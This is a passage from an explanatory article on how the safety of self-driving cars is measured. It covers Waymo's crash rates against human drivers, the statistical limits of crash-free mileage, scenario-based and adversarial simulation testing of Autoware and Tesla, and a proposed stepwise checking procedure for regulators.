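Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, that nearly all the descriptions contained redactions, and that reading them one by one will become impossible as fleets grow. They want the government to keep one record per crash, use the same injury scale as the police, and require every company to publish its mileage by month and place. Waymo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it supports a standard reporting system (*Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*, 2026).

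They also warn that an empty car has no occupants to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Among the occupied cars, 45% of crashes caused an injury or left it unclear whether anyone was hurt, compared with 19% among the empty ones. If the 45% had applied to all 64 cars, the rate of such crashes would have been 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Empty cars therefore explain part of the injury result but not most of it. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger.

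### Waymo's own figures and its critics

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It publishes these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the severity of the crashes counted. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its taxis are "more than 10 times safer" than the average driver. Waymo's own table gives a factor of about 19 for serious injuries and 5.6 for all injuries, while the institute's figure for all police-reportable crashes gives a factor of about 3. The factor of 19 is the least certain because it is based on about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at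 the human rate.

The human crash rate also depends on the method. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo estimates a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, and the institute estimates 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives extra weight to the busy districts where its cars drive, while the institute includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's cars do better than both human figures, but a car with a smaller advantage could beat Waymo's figure and not the institute's.

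Critics point out that the average driver is a low standard. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance data allow a slightly stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than for the latest human-driven models. The second figure rules out old cars as the explanation for Waymo's advantage, but bad drivers could still explain it.

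One criticism is that an empty robotaxi has no passengers to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes, which is a good answer. Another criticism is that robotaxis add traffic. Waymo says that total driving would have to rise by over 80% to cancel the benefit, but this understates its case. At 18% of the human injury rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replace to cancel the benefit.

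Waymo's defence of combining the mileage from all its software versions is less reassuring, because an update that damaged one skill would barely change a total that has built up since 2020. Waymo is right, though, that splitting the mileage would weaken the statistics.

Impact NYC reports that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire cars but significantly more serious or fatal ones. Miller quotes this claim in the newsletter *Changing Lanes* and rejects it. For the claim to hold on Waymo's count, the for-hire drivers would need to have fewer than one such crash per 90 million miles, about a nineteenth of the human rate in Waymo's cities, which is hard to believe. But Waymo's rate depends on its definition, because it counts a crash as serious only if it is classed that way in the police report. By the severity that companies report, the institute's data include two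 serious crashes in 50 million miles, a rate more than three times as high.

### Fleets without a published mileage

No such comparison exists for other companies. The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, and 10 for Zoox. Neither company published the mileage needed to judge whether those numbers are high or low.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and can show which types are unusually common in a fleet. A larger share doesn't mean a higher rate, though. In the institute's data, two-vehicle crashes in which the Waymo was rear-ended made up 20% of Waymo's crashes, compared with 11% for human drivers, yet Waymo's rate of being rear-ended in such crashes was 40% lower.

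There is also no public crash rate for a driverless fleet that relies on cameras alone. The glare investigation described earlier concerns Tesla's supervised system, and its crash counts don't include mileage. Crash records therefore can't yet show whether camera-only cars are safer or more dangerous than people on average.

### What a clean record proves

The earlier formula for how much driving it takes to see a rare event, n ≥ 3/p, also works in reverse. After n miles without a crash, we can be 95% confident that

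rate ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* reports that 36,640 people died on American roads last year. Over about 3.2 trillion miles, that is roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, at the low end of the range of 1.1 to 1.4 that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives for the years since 2014. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

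3 ÷ (1.1 per 100 million) ≈ 270 million miles

without a single death. Waymo's total has just reached that distance, but Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

The national rate includes motorways and country roads. On the city streets in the institute's study, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time by chance.

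A fleet that has some fatal crashes needs more miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. If its true rate were half the human rate on city streets, it would typically have three fatal crashes in 271 million miles where people would have six, and chance could easily explain the difference. In a billion miles, it would typically have 11 where people would have 22, which is convincing. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also gives a figure of a billion miles in The New Republic and says, "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet."

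The worst case is much harder to check. Suppose a dangerous scenario occurs once every million miles, and human drivers crash in one of every 1,000 encounters with it. In 271 million miles, the fleet would meet it about 271 times. If the fleet never crashed in those encounters, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its crash risk at 3/271, or about 1.1% per encounter, which is 11 times the human risk. Lowering that bound to the human risk would take 3,000 encounters without a crash, or about three billion miles of driving.

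A failure would hardly change the average either. The table starts with Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles in the institute's study and adds crashes from this invented scenario.

| Car's crash risk in the scenario | Crashes added per million miles | Overall rate compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, like people | 0.001 | −68% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | −68% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | −56% |
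| Every time | 1 | −44% |

A car that crashed every single time would still look much safer than people overall.

Even common categories can have too few crashes for a reliable comparison. In the institute's study, Waymo's cars hit or were hit by three cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's later data, with over five times the mileage, include nine crashes that injured cyclists, where 65 would be expected at the human rate. More driving resolved that question, but it may not resolve questions about fog, dust or low sun, because nobody publishes how many miles self-driving cars and people drive in each.

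Some failures don't end in a crash. Smart Cities Dive notes that Waymo's cars have driven into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles. A crash rate leaves out most such events, although they may show most clearly which situations people handle better.

### Choosing scenarios by difficulty

Staged tests can create encounters that happen too rarely on the road. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that an outside body could run without access to a car's software. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test and covers 14 set skills. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car into full simulated traffic.

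In the competency test, a few numbers define each case. For a cut-in, they are the distance to the other vehicle and the difference in speed when it starts to move over. The researchers took the realistic range of these numbers from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They then graded each case by the braking needed to avoid a crash:

| Risk level | Share of recorded human responses that braked at least this hard | Used in the test |
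|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Over 80% | No |
| Low | 10–80% | Yes |
| Medium | 1–10% | Yes |
| High | Under 1% | Yes, most densely |
| Infeasible | None | No |

These levels reflect how hard people braked, which may be less than they could have. Most recorded cut-ins are mild, so an attentive driver may easily handle a "high-risk" case, even if they seldom need to brake that hard. The top limit has the same problem. In the Aachen footage described earlier, the hardest braking was about a quarter of what an ordinary car can manage. If the recorded cut-ins are similar, some "infeasible" cases will be ones a careful driver would survive, and the test will leave them out even though the car might do worse than the driver there.

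The levels are also a poor measure of whether a driver notices danger in time. When the lorry pulls out 18 metres ahead, travelling 10 m/s slower than the car, a driver who brakes at once needs 2.8 m/s², but one who takes a second to respond needs 6.25 m/s². Missing information affects how soon a car responds, so a case with a low braking level can still be hard for a car that can't see the indicator light.

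No test can cover every combination of distance and speed. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The range of cases that count as similar has radius

γ = 1/δ

where δ is the risk of the case, so harder cases need closer spacing. When the passed cases together cover enough of the possibilities, the car earns a certificate at 95% confidence. In the cut-in example, they assume that no failures at all are hidden within range of a passed case. The confidence therefore depends heavily on the assumption. The cut-in test has 36 cases, and 36 passes in cases chosen at random would only rule out a failure rate above about 8%.

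### Six skills out of fourteen

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system popular with researchers. They ran each case three times in simulation, and the system failed a skill if it had a collision in any run.

Autoware passed six of the 14 tests and failed eight. The six it passed were responding to a cut-in, following another car, handling a vehicle that drifts over from the next lane, stopping for someone at a crosswalk, passing a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and obeying a traffic light.

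| Failed skill | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle straying into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

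The collision rates are more informative than the pass marks, since the bottom row is marked as a fail for seven collisions in 273 runs. A pass didn't always mean good driving, either, because Autoware overreacted in about four-fifths of the cut-in runs, and needlessly hard braking can cause a rear-end crash.

The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on a real track at about 20 mph. In five cases a dummy car turned left across its path, and in five a dummy child crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten. These tests are useful because the car relied on its own sensors. But if the cases were random, ten passes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. Liu and colleagues present the track tests as a demonstration of the method, not a full assessment.

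A more important limit here is that the researchers gave Autoware the true position of every road user instead of making it use cameras or lidar. This isolates the software's decisions, but sensors had no effect on the results, so the test can't reveal a gap caused by missing information.

### Searching for failures

The Driving Intelligence Test is designed to find dangers that nobody has listed. At any moment, each simulated driver has a small chance of making a human mistake, failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Liu and colleagues adjusted these chances until the simulated human traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records.

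Waiting for such mistakes would take too long, so an adversarial search makes them more common. At each moment, the program scores every move a nearby driver could make:

criticality = probability of the move × chance that it causes a crash

It picks the vehicle with the highest total score and makes its dangerous moves more likely, while the rest of the traffic drives normally. To get an honest crash rate, it then gives each run x a weight:

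W(x) = P(x)/q(x)

where P is the run's probability in normal traffic and q its probability in the hostile version. Suppose a dangerous cut-in normally happens in one encounter in 100,000 and the test makes it happen in one in 10. Each resulting crash then counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash. If 1,000 simulated encounters include 100 such cut-ins and 20 crashes, the estimated rate is 20/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or two per million encounters. Normal traffic would take about 500,000 encounters to produce one.

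In about 3,500 runs of a route with junctions and roundabouts, the estimated rate for Autoware was 3,010 crashes per million miles, around 1,000 times the human rate. The search also exposed specific faults. Autoware kept going when it had right of way, even if another driver clearly wasn't going to stop. It stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light. At one small roundabout, it got stuck when another vehicle slightly blocked its path, a bug its developers later fixed.

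The roundabout bug appeared only when the two vehicles were in a very specific position relative to each other, which shows that a car can pass one test case and fail a very similar one.

A search can prove that a failure exists, but finding none is much weaker evidence that there are none. The program estimates the chance of a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the car, so it concentrates on situations that would be hard for people. A car that can't hear sirens may fail where a person would have no trouble, and the search is unlikely to test those situations. It also can't find hazards that the simulator lacks. If the simulated ambulances have no sirens, the search can't show that the car needs a microphone.

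### A checking procedure

Combining the three kinds of evidence can make up for some of these weaknesses. For example, a regulator could combine them as follows for the car without a microphone.

1. **Set the terms.** Before any testing, the regulator fixes the list of scenarios, the reference driver, the outcome measure and the largest permitted gap. This step fails if the list omits a hazard or merges it with safer encounters, for example by counting hidden ambulances as ordinary junctions.

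2. **Calculate a bound for each scenario.** If the bound is below the permitted gap, only its assumptions need checking. The bound fails by being too high when the recordings lack what drivers responded to, such as a siren. It fails by being too low when an assumption is wrong, such as the assumption that needless braking is nearly harmless.

3. **Stage the scenarios that the bound can't clear.** Both people and the car take part, and the car uses its real sensors. About 300 trials without a crash would limit the car's crash risk to 1% in that scenario. To have 95% confidence in 100 scenarios at once, each needs about 760 trials. The tests fail if they leave out the siren, or if the human drivers expect an emergency.

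4. **Search for missing scenarios.** Any new failure goes on the list and back to step 2. The search fails where the simulator is incomplete, or where it looks only for situations that would trouble a human driver.

5. **Allow a limited fleet and count encounters as well as crashes.** If a scenario comes up once in a million miles and the tests limit the crash risk to 1%, it should cause at most one crash per 100 million miles. Road data can also limit the risk from hazards that nobody listed: 271 million miles without a new kind of crash would mean that such crashes happen at most once in about 90 million miles. This step fails if the company doesn't record how often each scenario occurs, or if a software update makes the earlier miles a poor guide to the new version.

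6. **Compare the predictions with the road.** If the tests predict two crashes of some kind and the fleet has nine, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the regulator should suspend the car in those conditions and find out which earlier step went wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence when the numbers are small. If the tests predict 0.1 crashes and the true figure is five times higher, the fleet will still have none 61% of the time.
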